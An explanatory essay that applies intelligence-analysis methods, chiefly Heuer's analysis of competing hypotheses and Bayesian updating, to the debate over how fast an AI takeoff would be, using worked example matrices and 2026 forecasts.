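# Structured analytic techniques and the dispute over AI takeoff

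## What is disputed about AI takeoff, and what are structured analytic techniques?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No one has yet observed a complete takeoff, and researchers disagree about how long it will take and how smooth it will be. Much of the disagreement is about a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research helps to build better AI, which then does the research faster. If that loop keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion, but chips, data or good ideas could run short first.

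Intelligence agencies often face questions on which the evidence is thin and experts disagree. One response is to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for writing down an analyst's hypotheses, evidence or assumptions so that others can check them. Analysts developed them for problems such as foreign weapons programmes, but the procedures are not specific to that subject, and the dispute over AI takeoff also involves thin evidence and disagreement among experts.

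### What people mean by takeoff

People who argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often mean different things by those words. To address this confusion, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a post on an online forum for AI safety research, lists about a dozen usages. Three of them matter most here.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between a system at roughly human level and one with an intellect vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He is concerned with how much time people would have to react. Over decades, governments can respond and engineers can try out one modest advance after another, but a takeoff of a few days leaves time for neither. The weakest part of this definition is its starting point, because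 AI is likely to pass human ability in some fields long before others, and there may be no date on which it "reaches human level". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by economic growth instead. On his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year and needs more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. The test is attractive because statisticians could apply it using published accounts, though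 only after the fact. It also allows for the view that output will never double in a year, which appears in the forum post as "no takeoff".

The economist Robin Hanson cares less about how long takeoff takes than about who achieves it. He set out the question in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the gains to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he can find is that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and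 video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to rewrite itself differs in kind from a team with good software, because past a certain point each improvement would feed directly into the next, all within one system. Hanson also expects machine intelligence to bring extraordinary growth, with output doubling over months, but he expects that growth to be spread over many projects that copy and trade with each other. Speed matters little to this disagreement, except that a slower runaway would give others more chance to intervene. Yudkowsky wrote that a runaway lasting two years would support his argument as well as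 one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if a two-year runaway became visible after one year, the rest of the world might have a year to destroy it.

A made-up case shows how differently the definitions can classify the same events. Suppose one company's systems go from human level to vastly superhuman in eight months, and two rivals follow within weeks. Licensing, factory building and cautious customers then slow the economic effects, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on Christiano's test. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky's scenario, because no single project pulls far ahead of the others. Without the economic delays, the same laboratory progress could count as fast on Christiano's test.

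### Gradual, rapid, or held back by bottlenecks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, sorts the views conveniently. Language models wrote most of its prose while the human authors directed, checked and revised, and it contains no new data, so it is more useful as a guide to the positions than as evidence for any of them. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of takeoff as a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a disputant's overall view. Like Bostrom, they are mainly concerned with the growth of AI's abilities, and they discuss the spread of AI through the economy separately.

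People who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, because a cruder version of a technology is nearly always easier to build than a good one. They expect companies to use each version, so that weaker systems will have transformed the world before the strongest arrive. Progress to substantially superhuman AI would then take years, leaving time to notice trouble and adapt. The pattern fits most past technologies, though Christiano, who makes the argument, concedes that nuclear weapons are a large exception. The argument leaves open when this process begins. Sarma and colleagues point out that even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

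The argument for a rapid takeoff is that once AI systems do a large share of AI research, years of progress could fit into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before the company has released anything. Cruder versions would still come first, but they might exist only briefly and in private, and the public would then never get the warning that gradualists count on. Yudkowsky also doubts that progress would naturally stop at human level, because human thinking has many visible flaws and correcting them would be enough to take a mind well past that level. Hanson disagreed, replying that people can notice a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as when someone sees that a car's bumper is too heavy but has no idea how to make a car.

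That reply resembles the position that Sarma and colleagues call the persistent bottleneck. Its defenders can accept that AI will one day do all of AI research and still expect superintelligence to take a decade or more after that. Each improvement in algorithms may be harder to find than the last, or progress may be limited by hardware, data and theoretical insights that more artificial researchers cannot easily provide. This position differs from gradual takeoff because Christiano expects enormous acceleration without a jump, whereas believers in bottlenecks doubt the acceleration. Critics answer that very capable systems would find ways around the obstacles. A practical merit of the bottleneck position is that the obstacles it proposes are specific, and researchers can measure some of them.

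### The dispute in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, publicly changed his mind about AI timelines on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He argues that automating AI research would fit so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

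Progress in mathematics moved Patel most. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. By the time he wrote, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits this kind of ability even better, because many mathematicians value a proof chiefly for the theory that comes with it, while AI companies want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter. A tireless search through neighbouring fields may be a good way to find such recipes. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry, and replies that AI solved the Millennium problem anyway. The analogy with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little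 computation, but a company may need a great deal of computing time to find out whether a training recipe works at full scale, and someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect to find one there.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) addressed readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel was somewhat sympathetic, having argued for a year and a half that gaps in the models' basic learning abilities limit their productivity.

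Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is doubtful about the explosion itself. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil traced their disagreement to the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use both, for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Patel's written summary of the episode gives Erdil's figure as around 20% before 2029 and his median date for full automation as 2040. Both guests agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not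 huge.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's account of Christiano's estimate that, on the current path, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. World output is nowhere near doubling every four years. If superintelligence did arrive that soon, the takeoff would count as slow on Christiano's own 2018 test only if the economy lagged years behind the laboratories.

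These figures are estimates of different things. Patel's 2030 is a date for a level of ability, Erdil's 10–20% is the probability of a mechanism, and the 2040 median is for full automation. Someone could accept Patel's date and still expect a gradual takeoff, if AI's abilities are already improving and continue to improve smoothly.

### Why the evidence is thin

Forecasters earn trust by being right repeatedly, but no one has yet had the chance to be right about an AI takeoff. Sarma and colleagues found no resolved forecasts even for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A good record on short, well-defined questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a named test by a named year, may not carry over to these larger ones. Expertise has not been much of a guide either. They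 cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

History offers few comparisons for AI takeoff. Hanson counts at most three occasions on which a burst of mutually improving tools substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Even these can mislead. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that someone who extrapolated the nineteenth century from the eighteenth would have badly underestimated it unless they had foreseen the industrial revolution. With so few cases, a forecast depends mostly on which comparison the forecaster chooses.

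Asking experts fills the gap poorly, because their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year difference.

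AI companies hold the most telling evidence about the research loop. Their productivity figures, logs of code changes and records of research projects would show how far AI is speeding up AI research, but the companies keep most of this private. Outsiders have relied largely on what laboratory researchers say, and those researchers have reasons to play up AI's contribution. Some of the evidence has started to come out. The independent evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and concluded, according to Patel, that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. Figures for the share of research done by AI are harder to interpret, because that share may have to rise just to maintain the present pace.

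Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which people lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. More data would not end such a dispute, because each side would go on interpreting the data in its own way. It would help if each side first wrote down which observations it would count as evidence, which view they would support, and how much weight they would carry. Structured analytic techniques are largely meant to get analysts to do this.

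### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, who is associated with the best-known structured analytic technique, spent 24 years on the operational side of the CIA, a career that the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer* describes as nearly forgotten. He retired in 1979 but kept working as a contractor and consultant. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for the agency's analysts, explaining experiments in cognitive psychology in terms they could use. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles. The book examines how people reach judgements from incomplete and ambiguous information. They build a model of the situation, then fit new information into it when they should be using that information to test it.

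In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, writes that experts fall into the same traps as everyone else, and that the confidence that comes with expertise can make the results worse. This was awkward for the CIA, which usually responded to failure by seeking more expertise. He recalls forecasts that had valid logic and almost unanimous support but were completely wrong because one plausible premise was false. Demanding better work had limits too. Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, repeatedly sent back drafts for weak evidence and poor argument. Standards rose sharply, but the CIA veteran Jack Davis notes in the book's introduction that analysts had no guidelines for meeting them and wasted a good deal of effort. A procedure with definite steps partly supplies those guidelines. In Heuer's own procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH),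 the analyst scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix.

Two failures turned structured analytic techniques from a specialist interest into official US policy. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 caught the intelligence agencies unprepared, and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 inspectors found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that American analysts had described. In 2004 Congress passed a reform law that created a Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for ensuring that agencies considered alternative analyses. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, date the growth in the techniques' use to the years after the Iraq failure. One agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, began training all its new analysts in four of them. The US government published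 a short public manual, the *Tradecraft Primer*, in 2009, and Heuer co-wrote a longer handbook in 2010. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite both but caution that success depends on how well such efforts allow for the strengths and weaknesses of human judgement.

The *Primer* divides the techniques into three families:

- Diagnostic techniques bring assumptions and arguments into the open. ACH belongs here. So does the key assumptions check, in which an analyst lists the assumptions a conclusion rests on and asks of each how well supported it is and what follows if it is false. Indicators are observable events or measurements, named in advance, that would count for or against a hypothesis.
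- Contrarian techniques attack the prevailing view. In a team convinced that an intelligence explosion is coming, one member might have to argue as devil's advocate for bottlenecks, or two teams might build rival cases.
- Imaginative techniques widen the range of possibilities. Analysts brainstorm, or write out several alternative futures without choosing between them.

Structured analytic techniques are meant to counter biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring. People show confirmation bias when they read evidence as support for what they already believe, and anchoring when they adjust an early estimate too little as new evidence arrives. Both are easy to imagine in the dispute over AI takeoff, whose main camps were already arguing in 2008. The intelligence agencies seem to have adopted the techniques largely because the reasoning behind them was persuasive. Artner and colleagues found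 that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis.

Argument mapping has a different origin. An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. Philosophers used these maps to teach critical thinking to university students. Intelligence researchers adopted them later, when IARPA, the research-funding arm of the American intelligence agencies, began paying for new ways to help groups reason from evidence.

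### Prior, likelihood ratio and calibration

All this uses a small amount of probability theory, which a simple example can explain. Someone wakes up, sees that the pavement is wet and wonders whether it rained in the night. In this town it rains on one night in five, so the prior probability of rain, which is the probability before considering the evidence, is 20%. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 4.

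After a rainy night the pavement is wet on 95 mornings in 100. After a dry night it is wet on 10 mornings in 100, because the street cleaners have been past. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

(1/4) × 9.5 = 2.375

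Odds of 2.375 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.375 / 3.375, or about 70%. The wet pavement is diagnostic evidence, meaning that it is clearly more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The cat waits at the door every morning, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Some of the evidence that people cite about takeoff may also fail to distinguish between hypotheses. For example, the gradual and rapid positions both predict better test scores this year than last, and people who believe in bottlenecks can expect them too for now.

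The same arithmetic shows how far apart Erdil and Kokotajlo are. Erdil's odds are 1 to 4 at the top of his range (20%), and Kokotajlo's are 1 to 1 at the bottom of his (50%). A single observation four times as probable if a software-only explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil to 50% and Kokotajlo to 80%, so they could agree about what the new evidence means and still disagree about the forecast. If Erdil started from 10%, he would need an observation nine times as probable to reach 50%.

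Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who forecasts rain each morning is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they say "70%", and a year of forecasts is enough to check this. Takeoff forecasts can't be checked this way because Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% concern a single event, and either outcome is compatible with both numbers.

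## How does a matrix of competing hypotheses work on the takeoff question?

Heuer thought that most analysts begin with the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several answers. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer sets out an eight-step procedure for breaking this habit. The analyst writes down all the reasonable answers at the start and tests them against each other on the same evidence. This is done on paper because few people can keep five hypotheses in mind while working out how each item of evidence bears on them.

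Heuer conceded in a 2007 talk, *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, that the usual approach saves time and works most of the time, but he complained that it gives no protection against surprise.

### The eight steps

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses, ideally in a group whose members see the question differently. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst can't choose a hypothesis that nobody proposed. The group should also keep any hypothesis that is unproven but not disproved. Heuer's example is India's nuclear test of 1998, which came shortly after American agencies had concluded that there was no sign of one. The agencies had assumed that they would see any preparations, as they had in 1995–96. But American pressure had led India to cancel that earlier test, which gave it a good reason to hide its preparations the next time. Heuer argues that if analysts had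 listed a concealed test as a hypothesis, they would have found it very hard to refute. That is easier to say with hindsight, but the question he draws from the case is also useful for takeoff. If someone says there is no evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun, would outsiders expect to see the evidence if one had?

The three positions described earlier can serve as the hypotheses. They differ on how long it takes to get from AI that can do most AI research to AI far beyond human level: some years of accelerating progress (gradual), months or weeks (rapid), or a decade or more (bottleneck).

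Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions, because the judgement often depends on them. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they would expect to see if it were true, and notes what is missing as well as what is present. For example, the preparations an army has not made can be better evidence about whether it will attack than those it has made.

In step 3, the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then fills it in one row at a time. This makes the analyst consider how each item of evidence bears on every hypothesis, instead of following the natural tendency to collect evidence for a favourite. Many analysts write C for consistent and I for inconsistent. Heuer also allows each cell to hold the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

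The matrix below uses three observations that researchers reported in 2026 and probabilities invented for illustration. Any probability under 0.5 counts as inconsistent.

| Observation | Gradual | Rapid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length: the length of task that AI can complete doubles every few months | 0.6 (C) | 0.8 (C) | 0.2 (I) |
| Employer's standard: AI models fall short of what an employer expects of its staff | 0.7 (C) | 0.3 (I) | 0.8 (C) |
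| Backlog: scientists who use AI have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 0.6 (C) | 0.5 (C) | 0.9 (C) |
| Number of inconsistencies | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers rest on rough reasoning about each piece of evidence. One would expect fast growth in task length shortly before an explosion, but such growth would be surprising if a shortage of chips or ideas were already holding progress back. Models that fall short of an employer's standard are less surprising on a gradual path, or with a bottleneck, than just before a rapid takeoff. The backlog is most likely if testing ideas is what limits research, but it wouldn't be strange under the other hypotheses.

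In step 4, the analyst refines the matrix by rewording, adding or merging hypotheses and deleting evidence that isn't diagnostic. Heuer gives a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. He gives Saddam Hussein's public statements no diagnostic value, since Saddam might make them whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic because they are more likely if an attack is coming. In the takeoff matrix, the backlog is consistent with all three hypotheses, so the analyst moves it to a separate list as a record.

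Step 5 is to work down the columns, trying to disprove each hypothesis, and draw a tentative conclusion. Gradual takeoff ranks first because it has no inconsistencies. The rapid and bottleneck hypotheses tie for second with one each.

Step 6 is to ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items. Here it depends entirely on two. Task length is the only item that counts against a bottleneck, and the employer's standard is the only one that counts against a rapid takeoff. If the tasks used to measure AI are unlike real research, the bottleneck hypothesis could fit the evidence as well as gradual takeoff does. Heuer's reason for this step is that bad analysis often comes from a key assumption that nobody challenged, and the matrix helps the analyst find which assumptions to challenge.

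Step 7 is to report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the ones the analyst rejected. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves up to a 45% chance that a decision based on the judgement will go wrong. A government planning for a gradual takeoff would want to know how likely the alternatives are, because it may need a fallback plan.

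Step 8 is to choose indicators that would change the conclusion, such as a marked slowdown in the growth of task length. Writing these down in advance makes it harder for an analyst to explain away a slowdown if it comes.

### Why ACH counts the evidence against a hypothesis

The most distinctive rule, in step 5, is that the most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. Heuer argues that anyone can list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, so the length of the list means little, whereas evidence that clearly conflicts with a reasonable hypothesis is hard to find. He adds that looking for conflicts counteracts confirmation bias. He takes the principle from science, where researchers try to refute hypotheses and tentatively accept the ones that survive.

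Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that this misapplies Karl Popper. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", which a single fact rarely rules out. The takeoff hypotheses are also particular claims. In the matrix, fast growth in task length has a probability of 0.2 if there is a bottleneck, so observing that growth makes a bottleneck less likely but is far from ruling it out.

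Popper also never held that a surviving theory is probably true. Niemoczynski (2025) makes this point in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, and adds that a hypothesis may have little evidence against it only because nobody has found the evidence or because someone has concealed it. Heuer partly addresses this by telling analysts to ask whether they could expect to see the evidence at all. But a hypothesis can also avoid inconsistencies by being moderate. In the takeoff matrix, gradual takeoff has no inconsistencies because it makes none of the three observations very surprising, even though it isn't the best predictor of any of them.

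Mandel and colleagues show that the rule can discard evidence that supports a hypothesis. Suppose an analyst rates five items against two hypotheses, on a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The first hypothesis gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the second gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. If only the negative ratings count, the second hypothesis ranks higher, with −1 against −2, although almost nothing supports it.

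Heuer's rule leaves out less evidence than this example suggests, because strong evidence for one hypothesis is often strong evidence against its rivals, and the analyst then marks it as inconsistent in their columns. The rule leaves out only support too weak to count as inconsistent with any rival. Most of the evidence on takeoff is weak, so the rule could leave out a good deal of it.

### The same matrix under Bayes' theorem

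Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier rain example, works for three hypotheses much as it does for two. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of each observation if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, the priors cancel and only the probabilities in the matrix matter:

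- Gradual: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.252
- Rapid: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.120
- Bottleneck: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144

The total is 0.516, so gradual takeoff has a probability of 0.252 / 0.516, or about 49%. Rapid takeoff has 23% and a bottleneck 28%.

Now suppose the analyst thinks most technologies run into diminishing returns and starts with 60% for a bottleneck and 20% for each of the others. The products become 0.0504, 0.0240 and 0.0864.

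| | Gradual | Rapid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH inconsistencies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability with equal priors | 49% | 23% | 28% |
| Probability with priors of 20%, 20% and 60% | 31% | 15% | 54% |

With the second set of priors, a bottleneck is the most probable hypothesis, yet the ACH count ranks it joint last. Less lopsided priors can also produce a ranking that disagrees with the count. The evidence favours gradual takeoff over a bottleneck by 0.252 to 0.144, a ratio of 1.75, so anyone who initially thought a bottleneck more than 1.75 times as probable as gradual takeoff should still think it more probable.

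Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, expect ACH to depart from Bayes' theorem under this condition. Heuer gives no guidance on how to combine prior beliefs with new evidence, so an analyst who ranks hypotheses by counting inconsistencies accidentally makes the strong assumption that they were equally probable at the start. In some intelligence problems the prior is a known frequency, such as the share of a population that belongs to each tribe. No such frequency exists for AI takeoff, but people still hold priors about it, and these may explain much of their disagreement.

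An analyst could add the prior to the matrix as a row, since Heuer wants assumptions listed alongside the evidence. "Most technologies run into diminishing returns" might be inconsistent with gradual and rapid takeoff and consistent with a bottleneck. The inconsistency counts would then be 1, 2 and 1, and a bottleneck would tie for first place. But the row adds one point however strongly the analyst believes the assumption.

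### Other difficulties

Sorting probabilities into "consistent" and "inconsistent" discards most of the information in them. The backlog is 1.8 times as probable with a bottleneck as with a rapid takeoff, but the analyst deletes it as undiagnostic. With equal priors, dropping it changes the Bayesian result to 51% for gradual, 29% for rapid and 20% for bottleneck, which reverses the order of the last two. Weak evidence can also add up. The backlog is 1.5 times as probable with a bottleneck as with gradual takeoff. An analyst following ACH could delete five independent items of that strength, even though together they would favour a bottleneck over gradual takeoff by more than seven to one.

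The cut-off also causes trouble because a small change in a probability can change the number of inconsistencies. If the analyst lowered the probability of the backlog under rapid takeoff from 0.5 to 0.49, the backlog would become diagnostic and rapid takeoff would have two inconsistencies instead of one, even though the Bayesian percentages would stay the same to the nearest whole number.

Items of evidence may not be independent. Suppose a second group reports that AI can also finish much longer programming projects, and the analyst enters this as a new row with the same probabilities as task length. The bottleneck hypothesis now has two inconsistencies and is alone in last place, though the new report may mostly repeat the old one. With equal priors, multiplying in the extra row as if it were independent would similarly cut the probability of a bottleneck from 28% to 10%. Bayes' theorem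 can correct for this by using the probability of the second report given both the hypothesis and the first report. If the first makes the second almost certain under every hypothesis, the second should change almost nothing. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that ACH has no equivalent instruction and no guidance on how to divide evidence into items. An analyst can therefore triple a finding's influence by splitting it into three rows.

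The hypotheses may overlap or leave something out. A bottleneck might appear late, after AI has sped up research for several years, and during those years the evidence would look much like a gradual takeoff. An analyst could give this late bottleneck its own column, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. It would have no inconsistencies, and if all four hypotheses started out equally probable, it would end up at 46%, compared with 26% for gradual takeoff. The original matrix may therefore have left out its strongest candidate. Heuer tells analysts to look for such distinctions in step 4, but the analysts have to think of the distinctions themselves.

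Bayes' theorem does not correct for a missing hypothesis either. The figures 49%, 23% and 28% add up to 100% only because the calculation assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true. A war or a strict international ban could stop AI development before any takeoff, but the matrix has no column for either. An "anything else" column would make the list complete, but it is hard to estimate how probable fast growth in task length would be if none of the three hypotheses were true.

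The hypotheses also overlap because takeoff has more than one definition. If AI advances quickly in laboratories but the economy changes slowly, one analyst might classify the takeoff as rapid and another as gradual. They would need to agree whether the columns describe laboratories or economies before comparing their ratings.

"Consistent" is also ambiguous. Karvetski and Mandel note that one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general impression that the two match. For example, if there is a bottleneck, the probability that models fall short of an employer's standard is 0.8. But if the priors are equal and an analyst knows only that models fall short, the probability of a bottleneck is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. On the second reading, this evidence would be "inconsistent" with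 all three hypotheses, because each has a probability below 0.5.

Even two analysts who agree on the meaning can fill in the cells differently, because each relies on their own theory of how AI progresses. Someone who expects a rapid takeoff may object that models could fail an employer's standard until shortly before they can do the whole job. They would enter 0.7 for that cell instead of 0.3. Rapid takeoff would then have no inconsistencies, and with equal priors its probability would be 41%, ahead of gradual takeoff at 37%. Heuer wanted ACH to stop analysts from reading evidence in the light of their favourite hypothesis, but they can still do so when they fill in each cell.

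### The matrix as an audit trail

Heuer told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He called the ranking by minuses a rough one, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a single symbol can't express how badly an item fits. An analyst who disagrees with the ranking has left something that influences their thinking out of the matrix, and should add it. The matrix then serves as an audit trail, showing what the analyst considered and how they interpreted it. On this view, several of the criticisms above don't apply, because they treat a way of organising thought as a formula.

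In a 2007 talk, Heuer said many CIA analysts had told him they liked ACH best as a way to understand their differences with colleagues. Two people who compare matrices can see which rows they disagree on and how much each row affects the conclusion, and referring to the matrix makes the argument less personal. Heuer hoped to go further with an online version in which any participant could add an item of evidence and all the others would have to rate it. He wanted agencies to find their disagreements early, because by the time they met to agree on a report, positions had hardened and bureaucratic influence often decided the outcome.

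This is the most attractive use of ACH for takeoff, but a standard matrix records only some of the disagreements that matter. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a bottleneck is the most likely outcome. Alice starts from equal priors but thinks that fast growth in task length would be quite likely even with a bottleneck, so she enters 0.6 instead of the original 0.2. Bob accepts every number in the original matrix but starts with a 60% prior for a bottleneck. Both arrive at 31% for gradual, 15% for rapid and 54% for bottleneck, since tripling a probability in the bottleneck column has the same effect as tripling the bottleneck's prior relative to the others. Alice's matrix shows exactly where she differs from a gradualist, but Bob's is identical to the gradualist's, so comparing the two would not reveal why they disagree. Writing the priors above the columns would show the difference.

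The audit-trail defence also depends on how people use ACH in practice. According to Karvetski and Mandel, analysts typically use software that turns their ratings into numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis, so it would be natural for them to treat ACH as a calculator. An audit trail is only useful if it matches the analyst's reasoning. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 9 of 25 analysts trained in ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. In his talk, Heuer based the claim that ACH helps groups on what users told him, and Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for it.

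### Weighted and Bayesian versions

The simplest fix is to weight inconsistencies differently. In the version that Dhami and colleagues describe, an inconsistent item of evidence counts one point against a hypothesis and a highly inconsistent item counts two. High credibility raises these penalties by 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, and low credibility reduces them by 0.3 and 0.6.

This doesn't necessarily bring the ranking closer to the one Bayes' theorem gives. If probabilities under 0.25 count as highly inconsistent, the bottleneck hypothesis now has two points against it and rapid takeoff has one, although with equal priors a bottleneck is more probable. The heavier penalty for task length makes the ranking worse because the analyst still gives a bottleneck no credit for predicting the other two observations so well. Weighting the evidence by credibility can change the ranking again. If the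 analyst has little trust in the task-length figures and a lot in the employer's assessment, both hypotheses score 1.4 and are tied again.

A British defence intelligence handbook uses a method that Dhami and colleagues regard as a significant departure from ACH. Analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, from 0 (under 10%) to 4 (over 75%), then add up the scores for each hypothesis. This brings supporting evidence back into the assessment, but adding is the wrong way to combine it. If the analyst added the probabilities in the takeoff matrix, gradual takeoff and a bottleneck would tie at 1.9 each, although the evidence as a whole is 1.75 times as probable under gradual takeoff as under a bottleneck.

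Adding does work with logarithms, because adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. The analyst can give each cell a penalty of −10 × log₁₀(p), where p is the probability in that cell. An observation that was certain to happen carries no penalty, one with a probability of 0.5 carries about 3 points, and one with a probability of 0.1 carries 10. The priors get a row of their own. With Bob's priors and every penalty rounded to a whole number, the takeoff matrix looks like this:

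| Penalty | Gradual | Rapid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (20%, 20%, 60%) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Task length | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Employer's standard | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Backlog | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 10 |

The hypothesis with the lowest total ranks first, so the order is bottleneck, gradual, rapid, the same as under Bayes' theorem. Without the row for priors, the totals are 6, 9 and 8, and their ranking matches the Bayesian order for equal priors. Every entry is a penalty, so Heuer was right that an analyst can rank hypotheses by the evidence against them. The method goes wrong when the analyst rounds each penalty to 0 or 1 or leaves out the priors.

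Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative to ACH, though they warn that it can be complex and that analysts may need software. On takeoff, the harder problem is finding the numbers. No one has a record of past takeoffs that shows how often task lengths grew quickly beforehand, so every probability in the matrix is a judgement, and a result such as 49% looks more precise than it is. The analyst can still vary the judgements to see how the result changes. With equal priors, for instance, a bottleneck becomes more probable than gradual takeoff once the probability of fast growth in task length under a bottleneck rises above 0.35, so two people who disagree about takeoff could usefully argue about whether that probability is above 0.35.

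Niemoczynski would replace the search for inconsistencies with a scoring method. The analyst rates how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, judging the item in the light of all the rest, and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. His example uses hypothetical evidence about whether India is testing nuclear weapons, including ambiguous seismic signals and new construction at known test sites. A concealed test scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no test 11. By his count, ACH would favour natural seismic activity because it has two items against it, while the others have three each.

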